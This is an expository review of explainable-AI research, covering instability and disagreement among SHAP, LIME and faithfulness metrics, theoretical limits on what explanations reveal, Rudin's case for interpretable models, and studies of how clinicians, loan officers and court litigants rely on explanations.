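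Hwang and colleagues want lenders and others to report how explanations vary over several runs. The repeated runs would take a lot of computing time, since one run for 9,000 borrowers took about 24 hours on a single high-end graphics processor.

Hwang and colleagues found that scores stayed close while the order of the features changed, but Patel found nearly the opposite. He kept an income model fixed, replaced people's exact ages with the midpoints of age ranges, and compared the effect on each explanation with the variation from rerunning the explanation method. SHAP's score for age changed by more than that variation in all six versions of the experiment, although the prediction flipped for at most 5.8% of people. LIME's score did so in only two versions, largely because LIME varied more from run to run. The order of the features hardly changed. A claim that explanations are "stable"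 therefore means little unless it specifies how stability was measured.

Other recent studies mix several sources of disagreement. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) examined a credit-risk model for which SHAP and LIME shared eight of their ten most important features overall, but home ownership ranked first under LIME and eleventh under SHAP. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared pairs of different models that gave a person the same prediction. Across 20 datasets, 76.8% of these pairs differed in at least one of SHAP's top three features. Two models can reach the same prediction in different ways, so this need not be a fault in SHAP. However, an auditor might find sex among the main reasons for one model's prediction and not for the other's.

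### Why the tests themselves conflict

Tests of faithfulness may not settle such disputes, because they can disagree with one another. *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* reported conflicts for tabular data. Later, *DocXEval* (2026), a study of models that read documents, found that two faithfulness measures had no correlation with any of the others. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) proposes building a predictor from the explanations and testing it on new cases. This test's ranking of four explanation methods correlated at only about 0.45 with the rankings from two established measures.

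That paper also points out that a poor score may reflect the form of the explanation rather than the method that produced it. Most attributions are additive, meaning that they give each feature a number and add the numbers up. They therefore cannot exactly reproduce a formula like the lender's, which gives extra points for combining a steady job with low debts.

In November 2026, Grant Shanklin, Jiří Němeček and Asia Biega gave a more general answer in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*. They built a model with four inputs that scores 20 when all are present. Removing one input at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. They judged three explanations by comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which use each explanation's top two inputs, and by infidelity, the average squared gap between the changes an explanation predicts and the changes that occur.

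| Scores given to the four inputs | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation scores best on one measure, and all the measurements are correct. The top explanation exactly predicts the effect of removing any single input, but the model scores only 1 when given just the two inputs that explanation ranks highest.

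The three researchers conclude that each test checks a different claim. Infidelity checks whether the numbers predict changes in the output, sufficiency whether the chosen inputs are enough, and comprehensiveness whether the model depends on them. A list of features could mean any of these, so somebody has to decide which claim it makes. They write a test as

faithfulness = A[ℓ(ω)]

where ω is a comparison between the real input and an altered one, ℓ judges the model's response to it, and A combines the judgements, usually by averaging. They show that eight published tests fit this form and differ only in how they fill in the three parts.

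This explains many conflicts, but the framework covers only tests that compare a fixed model's outputs for different inputs. Someone who thinks a faithful explanation must describe the model's internal computation would reject all eight tests. Shanklin and his colleagues acknowledge that view, but they argue that the tests share one idea of faithfulness using only tests that don't examine that computation. Making a claim clear also doesn't fix a bad comparison, such as the one in which Omar has a guarantor but no signature.

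In *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) added a penalty against stereotypes while training a model on judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. Accuracy and fairness did not change, but the sufficiency of SHAP's explanations worsened in all five training runs. It worsened in the same way when the researchers shuffled the word pairs behind the penalty. It is unclear from sufficiency alone whether SHAP became less accurate or the new model drew on more words, so that the top few were no longer enough.

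### What to specify first

The choice of claim matters for American lenders because the official commentary on Regulation B requires the reasons they give for denying credit to "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", but does not prescribe a method for selecting them. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed naming the factors with the largest Shapley contributions. Shanklin and colleagues imagine an applicant whose short credit history and heavy use of credit together add 4 points to a risk score, though neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley's rule assigns 2 points each to the credit history and the heavy use, so a notice with two reasons would name the late payments and the inquiries.

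That notice is accurate if "principal reasons" means the largest shares of responsibility. But correcting either factor in the pair would lower the risk by 4 points, more than correcting either factor in the notice. If the credit-use figure were a clerical error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it. When either of two problems is enough to trigger the same penalty, fixing only one changes nothing, so a notice that ranked factors by the effect of changing each alone would omit both.

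Before testing whether an explanation is faithful, a user should specify which output it explains, since a reason for a score may not be a reason for refusing a loan. The user should also state the claim being tested about the features in the explanation, which alternative cases are a fair comparison, and whether the claim must hold in all of them or only on average. If the method uses random samples, the user needs to say how much variation between runs is acceptable. It is best to decide all this before seeing any results, because a lender that chooses the test afterwards can pick one that its explanation passes.

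Suppose Ruth's letter gives "high debts" as the reason for her refusal. This is true if it means that she would have got the loan with low debts and everything else unchanged, but false if it means that her high debts ruled her out whatever else she offered, because she would have got the loan with a guarantor.

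## Limits in principle, and the case for simple models

Even a true explanation of Ruth's refusal covers only one application on one day. She will probably use it to guess how the model would treat a different application, such as one she submits next year. How well she can guess depends on what she already knows about the model.

### What an explanation rules out

Günther and colleagues start from all the models that the lender might be using, as far as Ruth knows. When she learns her score, she can discard every model that would have given her a different one. When she also gets an explanation, she can discard the remaining models for which that explanation would be wrong. If f is the lender's actual model, x₀ is Ruth's application and F is the set of candidates, these two steps leave

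F_predict = all g in F with g(x₀) = f(x₀)

F_explain = all g in F_predict for which the explanation is also correct

To test whether the explanation adds anything, the researchers imagine a random list of other applications and compare the combinations of scores that F_predict and F_explain allow. They call the explanation informative if, for long enough lists, there is some chance that F_explain allows fewer combinations than F_predict.

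An explanation can rule out some candidate models without helping to predict how other applicants will be scored. Suppose Ruth knows that the model is a decision tree, and the lender tells her that the slope of its score at her income is zero. A tree's output is flat except where it jumps, so she learns only that it has no jump exactly at her income. That rules out some trees, but the remaining trees can still give other applicants any scores that were possible before.

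An explanation can pass this test even if it narrows the possible scores only for people almost identical to Ruth, so passing means little. But if an explanation fails, Ruth can't learn anything certain from it about any other application.

### An example with one input

Suppose a model's only input is income, in units of €10,000, and the explanation is the slope at the applicant's income, which is 2. The applicant wants to know what another €5,000, or 0.5 units, would do to her score. The obvious guess is a rise of 2 × 0.5 = 1 point. But the score could also follow a curve whose rise over a distance d is

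rise = 2d + cd²

The slope at the start is 2 for any value of c. At d = 0.5, the score has changed by 1 + c/4, so it rises by 10 points if c is 36 and falls by 1 point if c is −8. If there is no limit on how sharply the model can curve, the slope can't be used to predict the score at a point 0.5 away.

Now suppose the applicant also knows that the second derivative, which measures how fast the slope changes, never exceeds 1 in size. The score can then depart from the straight line by at most d²/2, which gives

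1 − 0.125 ≤ rise ≤ 1 + 0.125

The rise must lie between 0.875 and 1.125, so the explanation is now useful, but it becomes less useful further away. At d = 4 the rise could be anything from 0 to 16, and beyond that she cannot be sure that a higher income would help.

A limit on the steepness of the model would not have been enough. If she knew only that the slope never exceeds 3 in size, the change over 0.5 units could be anywhere from −1.5 to 1.5. Learning that the slope is 2 at her own income would not narrow this range, because the slope could change immediately away from that point.

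### Results for the main methods

Günther and colleagues proved similar results for several methods.

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the model must be |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any differentiable function, or any polynomial | a function with limits on its slope and on how fast the slope changes, or a polynomial of limited degree and coefficients |
| SHAP (interventional) | a decision tree of any depth | a tree of limited depth |
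| Anchor with precision below 100% | a tree of any depth | a tree of limited depth |
| Anchor with precision of 100% | – | a tree of any depth |
| Counterfactual that may not be the nearest | a tree of any depth, or any continuous function | a tree of limited depth |
| Nearest counterfactual | – | a tree of any depth, or any continuous function |

This limit also applies to SHAP, even though SHAP takes account of the model's behaviour far from the applicant. Interventional SHAP scores depend only on the model's overall average and on its outputs for inputs that share at least one value with the applicant. A deep enough tree can assign any outputs to any finite list of other people, using regions small enough to avoid those inputs. Two trees can therefore produce identical SHAP scores for Ruth but different outputs for everyone on the list.

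Perfect anchors and nearest counterfactuals are exceptions because each establishes the model's decision for every case in a region. If the nearest approved application is three units from Ruth's, the lender would refuse every application closer than that. But software can rarely guarantee that a counterfactual is the nearest or that an anchor always holds.

Collecting more explanations does not help, because the negative results also hold for any finite number of explanations, as long as anchors do not overlap. A fact about the model itself would be more useful. If the lender told Ruth that its model was a decision tree that applies at most three tests to each applicant, SHAP scores would rule out some possibilities for other applicants.

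These theorems are about certainty, so someone who thinks lenders are unlikely to use wildly irregular models could still reasonably treat an explanation as evidence. The researchers leave that kind of reasoning to future work. They also accept that uninformative explanations can be useful hints for a developer looking for bugs, who can check each hint against the model, which an applicant usually cannot do.

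### Guessing a direction from SHAP scores

Often a person wants to know something simpler, such as whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower the score. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that SHAP and integrated gradients cannot guarantee a better answer than guessing. Their theorem covers any method whose scores add up to the difference between the prediction and a reference average, and which treats each feature separately when features do not interact. Whatever rule someone uses to turn such scores into an answer,

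(chance of being right if the score would rise) + (chance of being right if it would fall) ≤ 1

where each chance is for the least favourable model. Tossing a coin achieves ½ + ½, and always answering "rise" achieves 1 + 0.

The reason is clearest with a single input, to which SHAP attributes the whole difference between the prediction and the average prediction. If income is the only input, and an applicant scores 50 when the average is 40, SHAP attributes +10 to her income, whether a little more income would raise or lower her score. The proof for several inputs works in the same way. It keeps the model's behaviour near the applicant fixed and changes it elsewhere to give the attribution any desired value. This requires a flexible model, such as an ordinary neural network, so the theorem does not apply to linear models.

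People do read attributions this way. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer drug trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on a measure of patients' survival. In general, a score of zero does not show that the model ignores a feature.

Trained networks might behave better than the worst case, so the researchers also ran experiments. They trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and varied individual features to see how the outputs changed. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost all the tests, both at predicting the direction of a change and at identifying which features the model was sensitive to. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, probably because both tasks involved small changes. On images, every method was close to guessing.

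The researchers instead propose testing the model directly. Suppose a developer wants to check whether a 5% change in any of ten features could move the output by more than 1%, and knows that the output never changes faster than the inputs. About 20,000 runs of the model would detect over 90% of such cases without false alarms. A lender could do this, but a refused applicant has no access to the model. A counterfactual explanation at least gives her the result of one such run.

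### Why Rudin prefers simple models

If explanations are informative only when the model is simple, a lender could use a simple model from the start. Rudin argues that organisations should do this wherever a decision can seriously affect someone's life. She says that any explanation simpler than the model must be wrong somewhere, because if the two always agreed, the lender could discard the model and use the explanation. If an explanation matches a model's decisions 90% of the time, one person in ten gets a wrong account, and recipients cannot tell whether theirs is wrong.

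This argument works best against explanations that substitute a simple model for the whole model. A statement about one case, such as that Ruth would have got the loan with a guarantor, can be entirely true however complicated the model is. Sokol and Vogt (2023), in *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains*, note that counterfactuals are truthful about a model's behaviour but give only a partial view of it. Even a true local explanation often supports few conclusions beyond the case it describes.

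A substitute can also match the model's decisions and still be wrong about the reasons. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS, the reoffending score, with a linear model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin objects that COMPAS seems to be non-linear and may use race only indirectly, through its correlation with age and criminal history. Her objection shows that ProPublica's model could not establish which inputs COMPAS used, but it leaves open whether COMPAS treated black defendants fairly.

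Finding a good explanation can be hard even when one exists. Oh defends post-hoc methods but cites proofs that, for most non-trivial models, it is computationally intractable to find explanations that are both interpretable and faithful to the predictions.

### Three rules against 130 factors

Rudin's best-known example is a list of rules that predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years. A program called CORELS produced it from records in Broward County, Florida, by searching for the list with the lowest value of

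share of people misclassified + λ × number of rules

The number λ sets the penalty for each rule in the list. If λ is 0.01, the program adds a rule only if the rule corrects the predictions for at least 1% of the people. The program took less than a minute to find the best list and prove that no other list did better by this measure.

| Check in this order | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Man aged 18 to 20 | arrest |
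| Aged 21 to 23, with two or three earlier offences | arrest |
| More than three earlier offences | arrest |
| Anyone else | no arrest |

COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, yet its rates of correct and incorrect predictions on the Broward County data were similar to those of the three rules. Its longer form also leaves more room for mistakes. Rudin calculates that if staff mistyped 1% of the answers, more than half of the forms would contain an error. She adds that COMPAS ignores how serious the current charge is, which some judges may not know. The rule list ignores it too, but a judge could see that by reading the list.

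But experts designed COMPAS by hand rather than with complex machine learning, and Rudin says its documentation suggests that people could understand it if the company published it. The example shows that a secret formula was no more accurate than a public one, but it is much weaker evidence about whether three rules could match a large neural network.

A readable model can still be unfair. The list predicts an arrest for every 19-year-old man, even one with no criminal record. His lawyer could read that rule and object to it, which would be much harder with a secret score.

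The pneumonia model that rated patients with asthma as low risk is a stronger argument for readable models. Caruana and colleagues recounted that researchers had trained several kinds of model on the same hospital records, and a neural network was the most accurate. But a rule-learning program had produced a readable rule that patients with asthma were at lower risk. Doctors could see that the rule was dangerous, and the researchers decided not to use the network on patients because it might have learned the same pattern and others nobody had noticed.

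### How much accuracy simple models give up

Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models are necessarily less accurate. She reports that simple and complex methods often perform about equally well on tabular data with meaningful features. In 2018 the credit scoring company FICO held a competition that asked entrants to build a black box and then explain it. Rudin and her colleagues instead entered an interpretable model, which won a prize. She reports no difference in performance between the two approaches.

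She also worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, where the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%. Being able to interpret the results improved performance much more, because it helped the team find errors in the data and correct false assumptions.

*Why Is the Current XAI Not Meeting the Expectations?*, an opinion article in Communications of the ACM, also reports that interpretable methods can be as accurate as black boxes on tabular data. But on Lipton's clinical records, linear models matched the accuracy of black boxes only by becoming hard to interpret.

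Much of the evidence for simple models comes from researchers who design them, and most of it dates from between 2018 and 2022. It shows that accuracy does not always require a black box, but it cannot show that newer methods for tabular data have no advantage. Even small differences in accuracy can matter, since 1% of decisions is 10,000 for a lender with a million applicants.

To make companies look for simple models, Rudin proposes banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates this rule with the burden of proof on the deployer and predicts that few black boxes would remain in such uses. But failing to find a good simple model does not prove that none exists. CORELS can prove that a rule list is the best of its kind, but other kinds of simple model might do better. Rudin's weaker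 proposal avoids this problem because companies would only have to report how accurate interpretable methods were. A company that earns its money from a secret model would still have little reason to try hard to find an accurate simple one.

### Many models, different decisions

Rudin also gives a reason to expect that accurate simple models often exist. When data is limited, many models usually fit it almost equally well, and these models are called the Rashomon set. If the set is large and varied, it probably includes a simple model. This is a conjecture about typical data, so a particular task may still have no simple model that is accurate.

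Equally accurate models can give the same person different predictions, a problem called predictive multiplicity. Suppose a lender tests two models on 1,000 past applicants, and each is right about 900 of them. If the models make their mistakes on entirely different applicants, they disagree about 200 people. Test accuracy gives the lender no reason to prefer either model, but the lender's choice would decide the outcome for one in five applicants.

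A faithful explanation of the chosen model would not reveal this. One of the 200 might learn that her debts were too high and never find out that an equally accurate model would have accepted her. Choosing a simple model does not solve this either, because several short rule lists may be equally accurate and still give different results for her. Short lists would at least be easier to compare, to see why their results differ.

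Equally good models can have different explanations on non-tabular data too. *Signal or noise?* examined neural networks that classify electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity). The networks were trained on the same data from different random starting points, and all performed well. But attribution maps from different networks had an average correlation of only 0.52. Even for recognising a normal rhythm, where few parts of the recording should matter, the average was 0.57. A doctor who saw one map would not know how much of it was due to the random starting point.

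### When a simple model is not simple enough

A model that its developers find transparent may still confuse the people it affects. Sokol and Vogt cite a study in which people shown a decision tree tended to assume that the question at the top was the most important, which is not always true.

Their remedy is to process the model further, for example by extracting the few rules in a large tree that apply to one person, or by comparing neighbouring branches to find a counterfactual. The result is also a post-hoc explanation, but it can be exact because the software reads it directly from the model's structure. The lender could do the same for Ruth, who might be confused by the extra 20 points the formula gives for having both a steady job and low debts. People still need explanations of a transparent model, but true ones are much easier to produce and check.

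For some tasks, nobody has a simple model that works well. A short rule list cannot identify a tumour from millions of pixels or summarise a medical history written in ordinary prose. Rudin answers that even image models can be interpretable. She describes networks that identify a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with typical examples from training, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow, and adding up the similarities. These networks were about as accurate as the ordinary ones they were built from. A person can see which parts the network compared, but the network still computes how similar two heads are through many layers of calculation.

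### Approximations that help doctors

Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, accept that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model's reasoning but argue that such explanations can still be useful. Like Lipton, they note that people's own explanations are useful despite the same weakness. A rough account can help a doctor predict how the model's output would change with different inputs, and so decide how much weight to give that output.

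Hatherley and colleagues cite an experiment by Senoner and colleagues in which radiologists used AI to look for lung lesions on chest X-rays. The radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate when they also saw maps of the areas that had influenced the model. They were more likely to follow the AI when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. Hatherley and colleagues acknowledge that other studies found no benefit or even harm, and they call for more research into when explanations help.

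An explanation does not have to be faithful to improve average results. A map might help by directing the radiologist's attention to a suspicious area, which she then assesses using her own training. This is a good reason for a hospital to show the maps, but it does not mean that they show why the model reached its conclusion. The article in Communications of the ACM describes a map for a pneumonia diagnosis that covered much of one quadrant of a lung. The doctor could not tell from it whether the model had responded to signs of disease, the outline of the heart or some quirk of the image.

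### What scientists can learn from a model

In science, an explanation may be valuable because it suggests something to investigate. Oh gives the example of Klein and colleagues, who trained models to detect type 2 diabetes from images of pancreatic tissue. Doctors have long focused on beta cells, which produce insulin. But the best model relied more on other cells and on nerve structures, and the explanations also highlighted fat cells. The researchers then measured the tissue and found that clusters of hormone-producing cells were closer to fat cells in people with diabetes, after allowing for age, sex and body mass index.

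In this case the explanation did not have to describe the model perfectly, because the researchers tested the idea on the tissue itself. Oh compares such explanations to the simplified models that scientists use in other fields. They can be useful despite being partly false, as long as scientists know their limits and test the ideas they draw from them.

Without such a test, even a correct explanation of a model can mislead people about the world. Suppose a blood analyser reads too high in warm rooms, and a diagnostic model corrects for this by subtracting an amount that depends on the room temperature. SHAP would give temperature a negative score on a hot day, even though it has nothing to do with the disease. The score describes the model correctly, but anyone who concluded from it that heat protects against the disease would be wrong. *Explainable AI needs formalization* reports that LIME,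 SHAP, integrated gradients and counterfactual explanations all give weight to inputs of this kind.

Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that better models and better explanations would not close this gap. Reliability means that the model's predictions match what happens. Neither reliability nor faithfulness shows whether the model reaches its predictions in the same way that nature produces the outcome.

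Saliency maps showed that networks trained to detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays relied partly on the markers that label the left or right side of the body. Swapping these markers between images confirmed it. The positive and negative images had come from different sources, with different markers. At new hospitals, the networks lost about half their performance. The maps were faithful to the networks, but they highlighted the markers in the same way as signs of lung disease, and only someone with knowledge of X-rays could tell the two apart.

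Testing at new hospitals might not expose such a fault. Suppose staff everywhere position sick patients differently from healthy ones. A model that relies on posture and a model that relies on the lungs would then make the same predictions at every hospital, so no amount of ordinary test data could distinguish them. Researchers would need a sick patient positioned like a healthy one, and they would look for one only if they already suspected that posture mattered.

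Even a model that is right about every possible case may work differently from the thing it predicts. A calculator and a child who carries the 1 get the same sums, but a perfect description of the calculator's circuits would not reveal how the child adds. Oh and Jin conclude that an explanation of a model can suggest how the thing it predicts might work, if other evidence makes the idea worth taking seriously. To show how it actually works, scientists need theory or experiments from outside the model.

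The same limit applies to transparent models. The rule that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia was easy to read and accurate for the hospital's past patients. But readers had to know how hospitals treated people with asthma to see why acting on it would be dangerous.

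## What people do with explanations

Many people who receive an explanation know less than the doctors who spotted the danger in the asthma rule, and they face different decisions. A loan officer who sees Ruth's score and a list of reasons has to decide whether to follow the score, while Ruth has to decide whether to accept the refusal, change her circumstances or complain.

### Following good advice and rejecting bad advice

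A professional relies on AI appropriately if she follows its advice when it is right and rejects it when it is wrong. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) analyse this in *Unveiling the hidden layer* by comparing a person's first judgement, the AI's advice and the final decision.

| First judgement | AI's advice | If the person switches | If the person does not switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | right | the advice corrects a mistake | the mistake remains |
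| right | wrong | the advice causes a mistake | the person avoids a mistake |

How often people agree with an AI does not show how well they tell its right advice from its wrong advice. Suppose a tool gives a loan officer the right advice on 90 of 100 applications, and she follows it on 90 and overrules it on ten. She decides all 100 correctly if those ten are the tool's mistakes, but only 80 if the tool was right on all ten.

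People's accuracy is a useful measure of whether explanations help, but it can mislead. Suppose that in a batch of applications, a reviewer would get 70 right on her own and an AI tool would get 90 right. If explanations persuade her to follow the tool every time, she will get 90 right without having learned to spot any of its mistakes. Something similar may have happened in an experiment by Lai and Tan, in which explanations improved people's decisions. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020) points out that the explanations made people more willing to accept the AI's predictions whether or not they were correct. The results improved because the AI was much more accurate than the people. In the paper's own experiment, explanations did not help people decide when to trust the AI, and accuracy did not improve and may have fallen slightly.

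Always following a tool works only while the tool is better than the person using it. A hospital may not notice when that stops being true, for example when the tool makes systematic mistakes about one group of patients.

### Clinicians and deliberately biased models

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations protect clinicians from such a tool. Between April 2022 and January 2023, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause.

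The researchers gave the clinicians two cases without AI predictions and six with them. Three of the six had predictions from a standard model, and the other three had predictions from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. They randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see image explanations with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a biased model that predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. Its explanations highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in these patients. A clinician who noticed this could have concluded that the model was not using signs of pneumonia and ignored its prediction.

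Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0% (95% confidence interval 68.3% to 77.8%). The table shows how it changed when they used each model.

| What the clinicians saw | Change in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard model with explanations | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

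The biased models reduced accuracy far more than the standard model improved it. Explanations reduced this harm by an estimated 2.3 points, with a confidence interval from −2.7 to +7.2. They may have made no difference or made things slightly worse, but they may also have undone more than half of the damage. Jabbour and colleagues conclude that the explanations did not mitigate the harm, which is a little stronger than these figures allow. It is much clearer that the explanations were not enough, because even at the favourable end of the range, clinicians who had them were almost five points less accurate with a biased model than with no AI.

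The maps correctly showed that the model was relying on the wrong part of the image. But the clinicians still had to notice this, work out that the model was using bone density as a proxy for age, and trust their own judgement over the model's. The study used written cases and biases that the researchers had planted, so it does not show how often clinicians would make this mistake with real patients.

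### When explanations have helped

The radiologists in Senoner and colleagues' experiment did get better at overruling a model when they saw maps of what had influenced it, possibly because they read X-rays for a living, whereas Jabbour and colleagues recruited general hospital staff. The task may also have mattered, since a radiologist can check the area a map marks for a lesion, but a map that marks a bone gives a clinician no direct evidence about whether the patient has pneumonia.

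Explanations can also help when the person and the AI are both wrong. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension*, people without medical training interpreted radiology reports. When both their own judgement and the AI's prediction were wrong, they moved towards the correct answer after seeing an explanation of the prediction. Seeing a bad reason for the prediction may have prompted them to think again. Recording only whether people followed the AI would not have revealed this benefit.

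Such results are not typical. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined experiments from 27 articles in which people chose among fixed options. In comparisons covering 4,589 participants, people performed better with AI advice and explanations than with no help, but much of that gain could have come from the advice. In comparisons covering 7,706 participants, people performed only slightly better with advice and explanations than with advice alone. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so the true benefit may be even smaller.

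Haag also found no significant difference between feature attributions, counterfactuals and explanations by example, but with 27 articles spread over the three types, a real difference could easily have gone undetected. *Exploring the impact of explainable AI* (2025) describes the evidence as inconclusive on whether feature-based explanations improve accuracy or reduce over-reliance.

Medical studies show a similar pattern. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with an AI prediction and 88.5% when they also saw a saliency map. The last increase was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight of its studies, or 15.7%, as having a low risk of bias. In another of those eight, researchers randomly gave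 118 people one of three kinds of explanation, and counterfactual explanations did best on understanding, trust and satisfaction. But the participants were not medical experts, and people can be satisfied with an explanation that does not improve their decisions.

### Explanations as a sign of competence

People may take the presence of an explanation as evidence that a system is competent, even if they learn nothing about the case from it. Hatherley and colleagues cite an experiment by Eiband and colleagues in which explanations that gave no insight into a recommendation produced about as much self-reported trust as real ones.

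In an online experiment by Matschak and colleagues, 200 people classified prices with advice from an AI, and some also saw which features had influenced the advice. The explanations made the AI seem more transparent, which directly reduced how often people gave up a correct judgement for wrong advice. But the apparent transparency also made people trust the AI's competence more and hold it more responsible for the decision, and both changes were associated with accepting more wrong advice. The researchers found no comparable effects on how often people accepted advice that corrected their mistakes.

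The experiment varied only whether people saw explanations, and measured their trust and sense of responsibility afterwards. People who were already inclined to follow the AI may have reported more trust in it, so the experiment cannot prove that trust caused the errors. Misjudging a price in an online study also has few consequences, and a doctor may feel more responsible for a diagnosis than a participant does for a price estimate.

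Other research links trust to over-reliance. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), people who trusted the AI more were more likely to accept its advice when it could correct their mistakes. But they were less likely to keep their own correct answer when the AI was wrong, which cancelled out the benefit. The paper suggests that the explanations increased over-reliance partly by making people feel that they understood the system. A company that surveyed its staff would probably take that feeling as a sign that the explanations were working.

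### The cost of checking

Checking an explanation takes time, and a professional has reason to do it only when

chance that the advice is wrong × cost of a wrong decision > cost of checking

Suppose the loan officer thinks a recommendation has a 5% chance of being wrong, and a wrong decision would cost the bank €1,000. A check that catches every mistake is then worth up to €50. If she receives 20 SHAP scores and would need two hours, at €40 an hour, to work out whether they make sense, the check would cost €80 and not be worth doing. But if the explanation is that the applicant earns too little, and it includes the payslip from which the software took the figure, she can compare the figure with the payslip in a minute or two and might discover that the software had read a monthly salary as a yearly one.

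A convincing explanation can increase the officer's trust and lower her estimate of the chance of a mistake. If she thinks the chance is only 1%, checking a decision that could lose €1,000 seems worth no more than €10. The explanation can therefore make checking easier and also make her less inclined to check. The loss would also fall on the bank rather than on her. Matschak and colleagues note that people have less incentive to make an effort when a single decision has few personal consequences, and that they look for ways to save effort when they make many similar decisions.

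This may be one reason experiments have had conflicting results. Hatherley and colleagues cite Vasconcelos and colleagues, who found that explanations sometimes reduced over-reliance, and Vered and colleagues, who found that they sometimes increased it. Explanations should help most when they point to something the person can quickly confirm, such as a sentence in a contract, a step in a calculation or a visible lesion. Predictions about the future are harder to confirm. The officer can check that Ruth's debts are as high as the explanation says, but nobody can check today whether she would have repaid the loan.

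### The right explanation for the recipient

A list of 20 scores might help the developer who maintains the model but is of little use to the loan officer. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2026) argues that what makes an explanation good depends on who receives it, what they want to do with it and in what circumstances. It describes a good explanation as one that fits the recipient's mental model, the beliefs a person uses to understand and predict how something works.

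In one example, a credit officer believes that an applicant's income is the only reason to refuse a loan. He receives 20 SHAP scores that he does not understand, decides the model is no good, and ignores predictions that would have improved his decisions. In another, a refused applicant receives a list of the 100 most important features, when it would have been enough to tell her she needed to earn $200 more.

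A recipient can also mistake an explanation of a prediction for evidence about the person. Martens and colleagues imagine a judge who sees that the most important features in a defendant's risk score were unstable employment, little community support and a criminal record. The judge rejects a plea agreement on that basis, although the model had rated the defendant as low risk. Credit applicants can make a similar mistake, because "why did the system deny me credit" is a different question from "why am I not credit-worthy". A model may predict repayment accurately from features that do not affect whether people repay.

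Some explanations can help the person who receives them but harm someone else. If a card company tells customers that it blocked a payment because the amount was exactly $500.00, honest customers learn what happened, but fraudsters can use the same information to avoid detection by choosing less round amounts. Other explanations waste money. Hardly anyone wants to know why a card payment went through, yet a company that processes 100 million payments a day would spend $1 million a day explaining them all if each explanation cost one cent to compute.

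Fitting an explanation to the recipient's beliefs is itself risky, because the easiest explanation to accept is often one that confirms what the person already thinks. Martens and colleagues acknowledge this, describing a doctor who follows bad advice because the explanation agrees with his own view of the case, although the model worked differently. An explanation meant to expose a mistake may have to conflict with the recipient's beliefs. For example, a map that highlights bone should conflict with a doctor's idea of how to recognise pneumonia.

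Martens and colleagues based their warnings on experience and earlier research, and call for studies of how often each problem occurs and how much harm it does. They also support legal proposals that would require developers of explanation software to tell regulators about its risks in advance, since recipients now have to judge the quality of explanations themselves.

### People who receive an unfavourable decision

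People affected by a decision usually cannot overrule the AI, but they may be able to appeal. In *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020), people discussed what they would want from an explanation of a decision about them. They wanted to find errors, such as incorrect data behind a poor credit score, and to learn how to do better next time. "You need the explanation to make the appeal," one American participant said. Another pointed out that an explanation might show there was no reason to appeal. A third would have accepted any result as long as somebody took them through the process.

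In November 2026, researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin reported that explanations make people less inclined to appeal. Their ResponseSource press release, *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, describes a study in which 859 UK adults imagined that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group learned how the AI worked, another how it had reached its recommendation in their case, and a third received no explanation. Participants then rated their trust in the decision and their intention to appeal from one to seven.

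| Measure | No explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the process was reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional confidence in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI worked) or 4.33 (how it reached its recommendation) |

The changes are substantial, but emotional confidence stayed below the scale's midpoint of four, and the intention to appeal stayed above it. The participants were also only imagining a ruling, while someone who has really lost a case has more at stake and has to consider the cost of an appeal and the chance of winning it.

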